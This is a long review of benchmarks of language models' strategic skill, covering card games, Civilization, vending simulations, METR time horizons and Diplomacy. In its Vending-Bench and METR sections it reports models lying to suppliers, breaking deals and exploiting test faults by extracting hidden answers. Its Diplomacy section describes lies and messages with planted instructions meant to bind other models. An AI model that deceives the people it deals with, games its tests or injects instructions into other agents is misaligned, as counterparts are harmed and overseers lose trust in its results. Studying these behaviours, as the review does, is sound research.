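The top four are too close to rank. Without Llama, the gap between first and last shrinks from 3.3 chips to 1.3. The ranking also depends on the score used. Ranking by games won favours models that often win small amounts, so its rank correlation with the ranking by chips is 0.77 (1 would mean the same order).

On the eight hardest games, the gap between the first- and last-placed models grows to 5.6 chips, 1.7 times the gap on all 50. The researchers measured hardness partly by the models' results, so the measure was likely to pick games that separate them. But choosing the eight games by temporal contingency alone, which doesn't use those results, still gives a gap of 5.2. Larger stakes explain part of the increase. When the researchers scale each game by how much its payoffs vary under random play, the ratio falls to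 1.35 (1.23 to 1.50), and under their strictest scaling it falls to 1.12 (1.01 to 1.25).

### Play against an exact equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games, 26 of them exactly, and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. Averaged over both seats, a model can at best break even against this strategy. The five strongest models did so, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (−0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal (0.46 to 1.32).

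A player can break even against an equilibrium opponent and still be easy to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against such an opponent, but anyone who notices the habit can beat them every time. The researchers gave the models the same prompt ten times to check whether they randomize when the equilibrium does. None of them mixed their actions as the equilibrium does, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. Being predictable does little harm in these games. If the model plays perfectly otherwise, an ideal opponent could gain about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra's predictability and 0.13 from that of the weakest models.

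The researchers also scored 66,306 decisions from the tournament by how many chips each one lost compared with the best action, assuming equilibrium play afterwards. The top models lost nothing in 98% of decisions on the easiest third of the games and 93% on the hardest third. For the weakest models, the figures were 89% and 69%. GPT-6 Astra stayed above 98% at every difficulty level. The models differed most on the hardest third, but the researchers could score only two of its 16 games this way, because most of the others were too large to solve.

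### Knowing the opponent's strategy

Another experiment tested how well models use information about an opponent. Three language models wrote complete strategy programs for 20 of the games. Five models played against these programs and were told the opponent's strategy in their instructions. Three of the five also played the same deals without being told the strategy.

Seeing the strategy raised the models' results by an average of 0.72 chips per game (0.19 to 1.30), although only GPT-5.4's gain was statistically significant on its own. In five games, the researchers could compute the best possible response to each program, so they scored the models on a scale from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it could read the program and 0.81 when it couldn't, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. Scores just above 1 are due to sampling error. Llama scored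 0.53 in both cases.

GPT-5.4 had a similar gap in hide-and-seek, where it used its opponent's belief well when told what it was but was poor at inferring it. Here, though, the models had almost no chance to infer anything, because each match lasted only one deal.

The results also raise a doubt about the opponent-dependence axis. Knowing an opponent's program was worth as much as GPT-6 Astra's whole lead over the average model. But among the simple programs that the researchers used to measure the axis, the particular pairing of strategies explained a median of just 0.06% of the variation in results, which would suggest that the opponent hardly matters. These programs choose their actions at random, with fixed probabilities for each situation, so they may have fewer weaknesses to exploit than a strategy that a language model writes.

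A language model graded the reasoning behind 9,778 moves in the tournament. Planning ahead was associated with higher winnings in games with high temporal contingency, as was reasoning about one's own cards in games where those mattered most. Reasoning about the opponent was not measurably associated with higher winnings in games with high opponent dependence. The tournament is therefore better evidence about planning under uncertainty than about modelling others, although modelling others is more distinctive of strategic capability.

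### How far the ranking carries over

After removing each model's average strength, the researchers used factor analysis to look for common patterns in which of the 50 games the models do well at. One factor explained 38% of the remaining standardized variance, compared with at most 33% in 95% of simulations of pure noise (p = 0.003). A second factor explained 16%, which noise could easily produce. Strong models lead by more on games that score high on the first factor, and these tend to be the games with high temporal contingency (rank correlation 0.73). So the games differ mainly in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. But all 50 are card games with betting, and the analysis can't show whether the same skill would matter in a negotiation.

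Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether the ranking held on games that were progressively less like the originals. Before any match, they predicted each model's strength on ten new games from the same generator, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 (0.84 to 0.99) with the results. On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83 (0.65 to 0.95). The last set had six games of other kinds.

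| New game | What players do | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Pursue secret objectives and accuse each other | 0.88 |
| Market Salad | Draft cards, some of which are harmful | 0.66 |
| Declare Race | Bluff about when to end the game | 0.84 |
| Board game | Move pieces on a partly hidden map | 0.79 |
| Market | Compete repeatedly as producers | 0.78 |
| Bargaining | Negotiate a contract with four issues and private values | 0.82 |
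| All six combined | | 0.95 |

These correlations would also appear if some models were better at everything. To test this, the researchers used LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between model answers, as a measure of general capability. LMArena alone had a correlation of 0.72 with strength on the six games. The partial correlation between the original ranking and strength on the new games, controlling for LMArena, was still 0.90, with an interval of 0.34 to 1.00. This suggests that the ranking reflects a skill LMArena doesn't capture, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the independent link is moderate or nearly perfect.

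The ten ranked models include some very weak ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Individual models' ranks also varied between games. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came first in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three new card games. All the games run on the same engine, so a model that handles long, precise rulebooks well has an advantage in every one.

The negotiation scores call for particular caution because they measure the difference between the two sides' payoffs. A deal worth 60 to the model and 50 to its counterpart therefore scores lower than one worth 40 and 10. The researchers also checked the models' own earnings, which had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking. The total value the two sides created was less closely related, at 0.54. Strong models mostly did better by claiming a larger share of each deal.

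Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence against the view that skill in artificial games predicts nothing beyond them. It covers only two-player games, so players can't form alliances. They also can't build reputations or learn an opponent's habits across matches, because they have no memory of earlier ones.

### Measuring imperfect play

An equilibrium shows what perfect players would do. Economists use *quantal response* to describe players who make mistakes, but make large mistakes less often than small ones. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. If one action has an expected payoff of 1 and the only other action has 0, a player with λ = 0 picks at random. The player chooses the better action with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, at λ = 1, and 92% at λ = 2.5. In a *quantal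 response equilibrium*, all players choose this way and take each other's mistakes into account when estimating payoffs. As λ grows without limit, play approaches an ordinary equilibrium.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, estimated λ for seven models and compared the results with human values from the economics literature. In one game, Strategic Claim, players privately receive a number from 1 to 6, claim to have at least that number, and may challenge the other's claim. The models' λ values ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, compared with about 2.0 for people in similar games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any one round by defecting but both do better if they cooperate, six models scored 0.01 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 1.10, compared with about 2.5 for people in repeated games.

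Pechon-Elkins and Chun suspect that these numbers, which put every model well below people, reflect a measurement problem. Near an equilibrium, the available actions often have almost equal payoffs, so even a careful player looks random. If two actions have payoffs of 1.00 and 0.99, a player with λ = 2.5 picks the better one only 50.6% of the time.

That explanation fits some of the data poorly. The average rate of bluffing in Strategic Claim was 35%, close to the 34% in the researchers' approximate equilibrium, but the models differed widely. With low numbers, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 73% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 11%.

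In the prisoner's dilemma, the problem probably lies in the method, which treats each round as a separate game. In a single round, defecting always earns more points, so no positive λ can describe a player who cooperates more than half the time, and the estimate falls to zero. Against an opponent who cooperates in 70% of rounds, a model would have to defect about 99% of the time to match the human value of 2.5. Yet cooperation held steady at around 70%, as it often does in experiments with people, and two players earn 3 points each per round if they both cooperate but only 1 each if they both defect. A low λ may therefore reflect a tendency to cooperate rather than a lack of skill.

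Comparisons with human λ values are also weakened because λ depends on the payoff units. If all payoffs are ten times larger and the choices stay the same, λ is ten times smaller. Pechon-Elkins and Chun caution that nobody has verified the human values for their versions of the games. The estimates also depend on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers replaced the story with a formal description, Claude Haiku's bluffing rate fell from 59% to zero.

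Other researchers measure how many steps ahead a player reasons. One of the three classic games in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) is the 11–20 game, in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 units of money and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other receives a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 takes no strategic thought, 19 is the best reply to 20, and 18 is the best reply to 19, so a player's choice suggests how many steps it has reasoned.

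Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, combined both ideas. In their model, players who reason more steps ahead also respond more sharply to payoffs, with λ equal to the number of steps times a game-specific constant. They report the average number of steps, τ, for 22 models on 13 games. They compared models with people on only one game, where 17 model configurations ranked above people, who were in the middle of the ranking.

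The two studies estimate different quantities for mostly different models and games, so their apparent disagreement about whether models have overtaken people may not be a real one. A model's τ also appears to vary widely between games. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.2 in two coordination games and 0.08 in a competitive one, while OpenAI's o1 scored 4.7 in that competitive game and 0.14 in a mixed-motive game. A single human comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the models would rank against people elsewhere.

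### Equilibrium play against real opponents

A player close to equilibrium doesn't necessarily win the most. In Strategic Claim, Claude Haiku had the highest Elo rating of the seven models although it tied for the lowest λ. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found a negative correlation between λ and performance across the models (−0.61), but with only seven models, this could be due to chance.

One of GENSTRAT's games shows how this can happen. It has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. When the other player bets, they either have the king or are bluffing with the jack. In equilibrium, a player with the jack bluffs 9 times out of 13, which makes the player with the queen indifferent between calling and folding.

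GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out this equilibrium in their reasoning. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which was right in this tournament because players who bet almost always had the king. Folding would have been a mistake against players who bluffed more often than in equilibrium. GPT-6 Astra bluffed with the jack against Llama, which was clearly a mistake because Llama called every time, and each bluff lost six chips. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall, but its strength in this game was −0.95 chips. The difference from its usual strength could be due to chance.

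## Long strategy games and simulated businesses as tests of planning

GENSTRAT's card games are short, so a model can win them without following a plan over hundreds of decisions or changing it when rivals interfere. The computer game Civilization V requires both. Each player builds a civilization over hundreds of turns and can win through conquest, science, culture or diplomacy.

However, each game produces only one result, no matter how many turns it lasts. In a game between eight equal players, each wins one time in eight on average. Over 28 games, a player would average 3.5 wins but could easily win as few as one or as many as six. A player who was twice as likely to win would average seven, so 28 games may well be too few to tell the two apart by wins alone.

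One remedy is to measure progress during the game. *DSGBench* (2025), a collection of strategy games for testing language models, uses formulas that experts designed for Civilization, such as new cities per turn and the share of technologies researched. But these formulas depend on the experts knowing what matters, and a player can found many cities and still lose. In *CivBench*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead used past games to learn which positions lead to victory.

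### From turns to ratings

Chen and colleagues recorded 23 features of each player's position at every turn, such as military strength, votes in the world congress and how far the player trails the leader in technology. They trained several statistical models on these features to estimate each player's chance of winning. For the main results, they chose a small neural network that evaluates all the players together, so that their chances add up to 1. They tested it only on games left out of its training.

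They then average each player's chances over the game, giving later turns more weight. Suppose a player's chance of winning is 10% a quarter of the way through, 20% at the halfway point and 40% on the last turn. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.525/1.75, or 30%. If the strongest player in that game averages 60%, this player's relative standing is one half.

When the winner of a game doesn't have the highest average, for instance because it wins a surprise science victory, the researchers correct the standings to match the result. They also use a regression to remove the average effect of each civilization, since they assigned civilizations at random but not in equal numbers. Without this step, some players would move two or three places in the ranking. They then fit Bradley–Terry ratings to the adjusted standings and report them on the Elo scale, with the built-in AI set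 at 1500.

### Checking the estimates

The researchers first checked *predictive validity*, meaning how well the estimates forecast the winner. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. Giving every player one chance in eight on every turn would score 0.109, and the neural network scored 0.079. Civilization's own points total, converted into probabilities, scored 0.088, about 70% of the network's improvement over equal odds. But the points total predicts poorly when someone wins by means other than conquest.

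The network's advantage over the points total was smaller in a harder test, where the researchers separated games with language models from games without them. The network scored 0.085, and the points total scored 0.089.

Chen and colleagues tested *construct validity* by asking whether the estimates depend on strategically plausible features, a narrower question than psychologists ask. In their simplest model, a player's estimated chance of winning fell if the player trailed in technology and rose with the player's share of the points. In the neural network, military features had little effect on the estimates, even in games that ended in conquest. The researchers suggest that the points total already reflects military success, and that a single turn shows little about how a war is developing.

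They also tested *convergent validity* by comparing the ratings from seven estimation methods. The average correlation was 0.925. However, all seven methods learned from the same games, and most used similar features, so their agreement mainly shows that the choice of method doesn't matter much. A stronger test would compare the ratings with a separate measure of the same ability, such as performance in another strategy game.

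### No consistent winner against the built-in AI

Seven models played in 307 eight-player games, and the built-in AI filled the remaining seats. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each played with two setups. In one, the model received a full report on the game every turn. In the other, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weaker models, summarized the information about cities, armies and events in briefings, and the playing model could choose what they focused on.

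| Model | Rating with full reports | Rating with briefings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

No model was consistently better than the built-in AI. Four of the 14 combinations of model and setup had ratings statistically indistinguishable from 1500: Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax with briefings, and Sonnet with full reports.

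The setup even changed which model rated higher. With full reports, Sonnet was 76 points ahead of Qwen, but with briefings it was 98 points behind. The researchers don't know why. Sonnet played only 28 games in each setup, and some models' ratings kept changing until they had played 50 or 60, so the exact size of its drop is uncertain. Still, a rating clearly measures a model and its harness together.

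Chen and colleagues also looked at when players changed the type of victory they were pursuing. Most language models switched two to six times per game, compared with almost 20 times for the built-in AI. They usually switched when their estimated chance of winning was already well below one in eight. This could mean they were slow to detect a failing plan, or more persistent than the built-in AI.

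Their preferences didn't always match their results either. With full reports, MiniMax mostly pursued culture but had its highest rating in games where it mainly pursued diplomacy. The paper gives that rating as both 1713 and 1660, and it comes from only 15 games. MiniMax may also have chosen diplomacy when its position already favoured it, so choosing it more often wouldn't necessarily have improved its results.

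### Strategy without tactics

The models in this version of CivBench choose technologies, policies and a type of victory. They also set 34 weights for priorities such as expansion, gold and attack, and numbers for their attitude to each rival. The built-in AI then follows these settings when it moves armies and decides where to put buildings, so when a language model plays against the built-in AI, both sides use the same tactical program.

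This makes it possible to test strategy separately from tactics, which language models struggle with, as Chen and colleagues note. But it also limits how much a strategist can affect the result. The researchers tested a null agent that kept the weights neutral and picked technologies and policies at random. Its rating was 1339, so by the Elo formula it should still finish ahead of the full built-in AI in about 28% of games. The 161-point gap is roughly what good strategic choices add when the tactics stay the same. Sonnet with briefings was rated between the two, closer to the null agent.

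A model also has to discover what the weights do, such as the effect of setting attack to 75, so its rating partly reflects skill with these particular controls. Chen and colleagues compare this to the position of real leaders, who often can't control exactly how others carry out their decisions. But the models conduct diplomacy by setting numbers, so their ratings are little evidence of whether they could persuade an ally or negotiate a treaty.

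The winner correction raises a different concern, because the researchers needed it in 146 of 551 games (26.5%), where the winner was not the player who had looked strongest overall. The total includes games without any language models. Some of these winners may have come from behind, while others may have had a good plan that the 23 features didn't capture. A player who conceals its strength until rivals can no longer react may be an excellent strategist, but it will have a low estimated chance of winning for most of the game.

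Removing the correction left the top ten places in the ranking unchanged and only swapped some neighbours lower down, so the broad results don't depend on it. But the ranking could still be biased against patient or secretive players, because the correction helps them only in the games they win. A player whose plan narrowly fails still gets a low score.

### When the model makes every move

In a separate benchmark also called *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had models play Civilization VI and make the tactical decisions themselves. The models used 76 software tools to move units, manage cities and conduct diplomacy, and they played alone against the game's built-in opponents. They won only 3 of 23 games, too few for the researchers to rank them, but the detailed records were more informative.

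In this version, a model receives information only if it asks for it. The instructions advised the models to check every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the model didn't check during the last 20 turns. The researchers did not establish whether an earlier warning would have prevented any of these defeats.

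Andrews and colleagues also checked whether the models carried out the plans they wrote down. They scored 142 commitments, such as founding a second city, giving one point for each that the model completed within ten turns and half a point for partial completion. The models scored 57.7%. With a limit of 20 turns, the score rose only to 63.4%, so most of the shortfall wasn't due to small delays. The models may have been right to abandon some plans, however, because changed circumstances can make a plan obsolete.

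### Running a simulated business

A business has a more natural score than a game, namely how much money it makes. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, uses this score in Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, the model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It must find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices, while demand changes with the season and the weather.

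The model's score is its final bank balance, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists as an average over five runs. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The model can see only about 69,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so it needs to keep notes. Some suppliers add a strategic element by demanding unreasonable prices or trying to swap the goods, but most of the work is keeping track of orders, stock and money.

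Long runs can fail in ways that a short test wouldn't reveal. Backlund and Petersson, who introduced the original Vending-Bench in 2025, found that models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops of irrelevant messages from which they rarely recovered. A model that can handle each part of running the business separately may still lose money over a year.

The competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models in the same market. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes the latest test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed over a simulated year. They could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 came first, with an average balance of $11,182.

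GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the others, and lied to suppliers. Price agreements resemble the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where undercutting the other sellers corresponds to defecting. Making and breaking them is strategic behaviour that the single-player version can't test. However, the final balance doesn't show how much of its money Opus 5 earned through deception rather than good management.

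Models can win without deception. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with honest tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. Lying also partly reflects a model's propensities rather than its strategic skill, and the rules of the single-player version emphasize maximizing profit. Under other instructions, a model might lie less and earn less on this test without being a worse strategist.

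In the competitive version, scores in dollars depend on the opponents, just as ratings do. A balance of $11,182 earned against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 can't be compared directly with one earned against weaker rivals. The money is also simulated, and earnings in a real shop, like the one in Project Vend, would be a better criterion.

### Long tasks without an opponent

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of performance on long tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then fit a curve for how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that models often struggle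 more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. The time horizon therefore largely measures persistence. It doesn't measure strategic capability, because nobody in these tasks has competing aims or responds to the model's plan.

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR also cautions that its task times are for people new to a project, and that models do worse on messier work. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for 12 hours.

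Cheating complicates newer measurements. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its attempts to exploit faults in the tests, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

The human times are another source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The same proportional increase in horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found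 that tasks become only slightly harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Results on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve rapidly on some tasks but were weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

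## Full-press Diplomacy as a test of language models

The board game Diplomacy requires models to negotiate in words, rather than by setting numbers as in the Civilization V benchmark. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe in 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres, each of which can maintain one army or fleet. The first player to control 18 centres wins.

Each turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private, and then write secret orders that take effect at the same time. No agreement is binding. The game has no dice and every unit has the same strength, so an army can't dislodge another without a second unit's support. The supporting unit may belong to another player, and much of the negotiation is about who will support whom.

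Full-press Diplomacy lets players communicate, unlike the no-press version. Full-press play draws on all six parts of strategic capability, from modelling others to detecting lies, but this makes the results hard to interpret. A player with excellent moves and clumsy messages may end up with as many supply centres as a persuasive player who moves badly.

### Cicero's wins and Cicero's messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a system that Meta built specifically for this game. Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

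Cicero uses separate components to choose moves and write messages. A planning program predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversations so far. It then chooses Cicero's moves and the moves Cicero should seek from the player it is messaging. A language model trained on messages from 40,408 human games turns this plan into a message, such as a request for support into Bulgaria. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero strategically. The league results alone can't show whether Cicero won through its planning or its messages.

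Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, investigated this in two ways. They first had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another, with only three of the seven copies in each game able to send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. Messages about moves worked best, but they brought just 0.2 more centres than random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France brought 2.8 more centres (2.0 to 3.6) than playing as Russia, the median power.

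So talking made little difference to Cicero in these games. But the comparison doesn't show that tactics made a large difference, because a good starting position isn't a tactical skill. Copies of the same program may also have less need to talk, since they already plan in much the same way.

The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It had 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. In that case, the chance of 20 or more wins would have been only about 1%, so Cicero was very probably the stronger player.

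To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before each negotiation, and recorded Cicero's plans as well. They counted an attempt as successful if a player made a move that someone else had suggested and that wasn't in the player's original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%. Since Cicero won most of the games anyway, they concluded that it relies on tactics rather than communication.

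However, the players knew that a computer was taking part, and they became good at recognizing it. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. Yet a detection program found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other, though only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real. If people distrusted Cicero because it was a machine, its low success rate may partly reflect their suspicion rather than the quality of its messages.

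Other evidence suggests that talk does matter in games between people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in human games, such as building rapport, apologizing and discussing moves. All eight correlated with gaining more centres that year, but only weakly. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, and even 0.24 corresponds to less than 6% of the variation. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a player who is doing well may have more to discuss.

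### From the board to a score

Cicero needed training on tens of thousands of games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that lets general language models play full-press Diplomacy without special training. The model receives the board as text, which lists for each territory who holds it, which units are nearby, how to reach the nearest centres the player doesn't control, and which moves are legal. The model also sees its current goals, a private diary, the orders from earlier turns, and its relationship with each other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

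The models negotiate for three rounds before writing orders. In each round, they all send messages at the same time, to individual players or to everyone. Each model then summarizes the talks, updates its relationships and writes its orders in the game's notation. If an order is invalid or the model takes more than 30 seconds to respond, the software tries again. If the retry also fails, the software orders the unit to hold (stay where it is).

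The benchmark games end in 1925 at the latest, and the score is

Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win).

Y_alive is the year a player is eliminated, or the final year, Y_max, if the player is never eliminated. SC is the number of centres the player has at that point. W is 1 if the player wins and 0 otherwise, and Y_win is the year of the win. The published scores imply that years count from 1900, so Y_max is 25.

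| Result | Y_alive | Centres | Bonus for winning early | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 25 − 15 = 10 | 53 |
| Survives to 1925 with 10 centres | 25 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

One more year of survival is worth as much as one more centre, or as winning a year earlier, so the formula gives similar scores to some very different results. A player with 17 centres in 1925 scores 42, while a player who wins that year with 18 scores 43. Survival also counts for a lot. If France held only its three original centres until 1925, it would score 28.

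### Twenty games as France

Duffy and colleagues had each model play 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Keeping the power and the opponents the same reduces the influence of luck, but the results cover only one starting position, which was the most favourable in Cicero's games against itself. Duffy and colleagues' 2025 preprint lists the scores of 12 models alongside the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, the general-capability leaderboard now called LMArena.

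| Model | Chatbot Arena rating | Diplomacy score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1451 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1420 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1409 | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 1396 | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1330 | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1316 | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1397 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 1345 | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1319 | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1329 | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
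| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1349 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1340 | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The top six are too close to rank, while Gemma did little better than a France that never expanded.

The two columns correlate at 0.651, which Duffy and colleagues take as a sign that the benchmark ranks models sensibly. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89. A correlation with general capability also can't show that the game measures strategic capability in particular. To show that, Diplomacy scores would have to predict results in other strategic tests better than Arena ratings do, as GENSTRAT's ranking did for new games.

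Some of the differences between models reflect how well they handle the notation. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders, a far higher share than in GENSTRAT. Most models also made more errors as they did better and gained units. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make far fewer of these mistakes.

The models also ordered their units to hold too often. For example, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders were holds. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times, each time urging the models to attack more, and Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell to 24.1%. Devstral-Small won 9 out of 10 games as France with the final instructions, up from 3 out of 10 with the original ones. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, even with so few games.

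Since the model hadn't changed, its 3 wins out of 10 understated what it could do. Part of the improvement probably came from overcoming a tendency to play cautiously. But the new instructions also included more examples of support orders, and more of the models' moves succeeded, so the models may have learned something about the game from the instructions.

Duffy and colleagues used simpler instructions for the benchmark because they wanted to capture how models play "out of the box". However, even the standard instructions in the preprint tell the player to expand aggressively and avoid holding. The scores therefore don't measure how models would play without encouragement, or the best they could achieve with it.

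### With and without talks

Comparing full-press with no-press games could show how much negotiation contributes to a model's score. Duffy and colleagues made this comparison with their two best models. With negotiation, o3 led Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79), but without it, o3 led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021).

The researchers noticed that other players stayed friendly towards o3 even when it had a large army. They suggest that these relationships may have made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, talks lowered o3's score by about 2.45 points relative to Kimi K2.

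But one lead can be statistically significant and another not without there being a significant difference between them. The margins in the table appear to be 95% intervals, which would give the full-press lead a standard error of about 2.46 points. This also matches the reported p-value of 0.79. The p-value of 0.021 implies a standard error of about 1.34 for the no-press lead. The standard error of the change in o3's lead is therefore

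√(2.46² + 1.34²) ≈ 2.8,

which is larger than the change itself. The 95% interval for the effect of talks on o3's lead runs from about −7.9 to +3.0 points, so talks may have helped o3 relative to Kimi K2 rather than hurt it.

The researchers would need about 200 games per model in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.45 points. They spent $250 on 20 full-press games with o3, so 200 would cost about $2,500 at the same prices.

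Even with more games, this comparison would have another problem, because the six opponents can't talk in the no-press version either, so they can't coordinate as well against France. The difference between the two versions therefore reflects every player's diplomacy, not just the tested model's. It would be better to silence only that model, or replace its messages with random ones, and let the others keep talking. The gaps between o3 and Kimi K2 also don't show whether o3 played better without talks or Kimi K2 played worse.

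### Replayed positions and broken promises

Full games are an inefficient way to study a single skill because many other factors affect the result. Duffy and colleagues therefore also took important positions from games and replayed one turn 30 to 120 times, changing only the condition they wanted to test. This takes about one eightieth as much text as playing the same number of full games to 1930.

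They used this method to study persuasion. They chose a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one negotiation phase to improve its relationships. Mistral-Small played the other powers. The researchers told the model playing Turkey which approach to use and ran 20 trials of each. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and messages with a planted instruction that claimed to bind the recipient succeeded 31%.

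A trial counted as a success if another power changed its relationship with Turkey from "enemy" to anything better, even "unfriendly". The recipient didn't have to call off an attack or support one of Turkey's units, so a success might not help Turkey on the board. The test also ended before anyone could discover a lie. In a full game, a liar may lose allies, and part of the skill of deception is judging whether a lie is worth that risk.

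The researchers also measured how often models broke their promises over full games. One instance of GPT-4o identified promises in the messages of four models, and another compared those promises with the orders that followed. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. The models broke about 60% to 78% of their promises to support a unit or join an attack, but kept promises of defence or neutrality more often.

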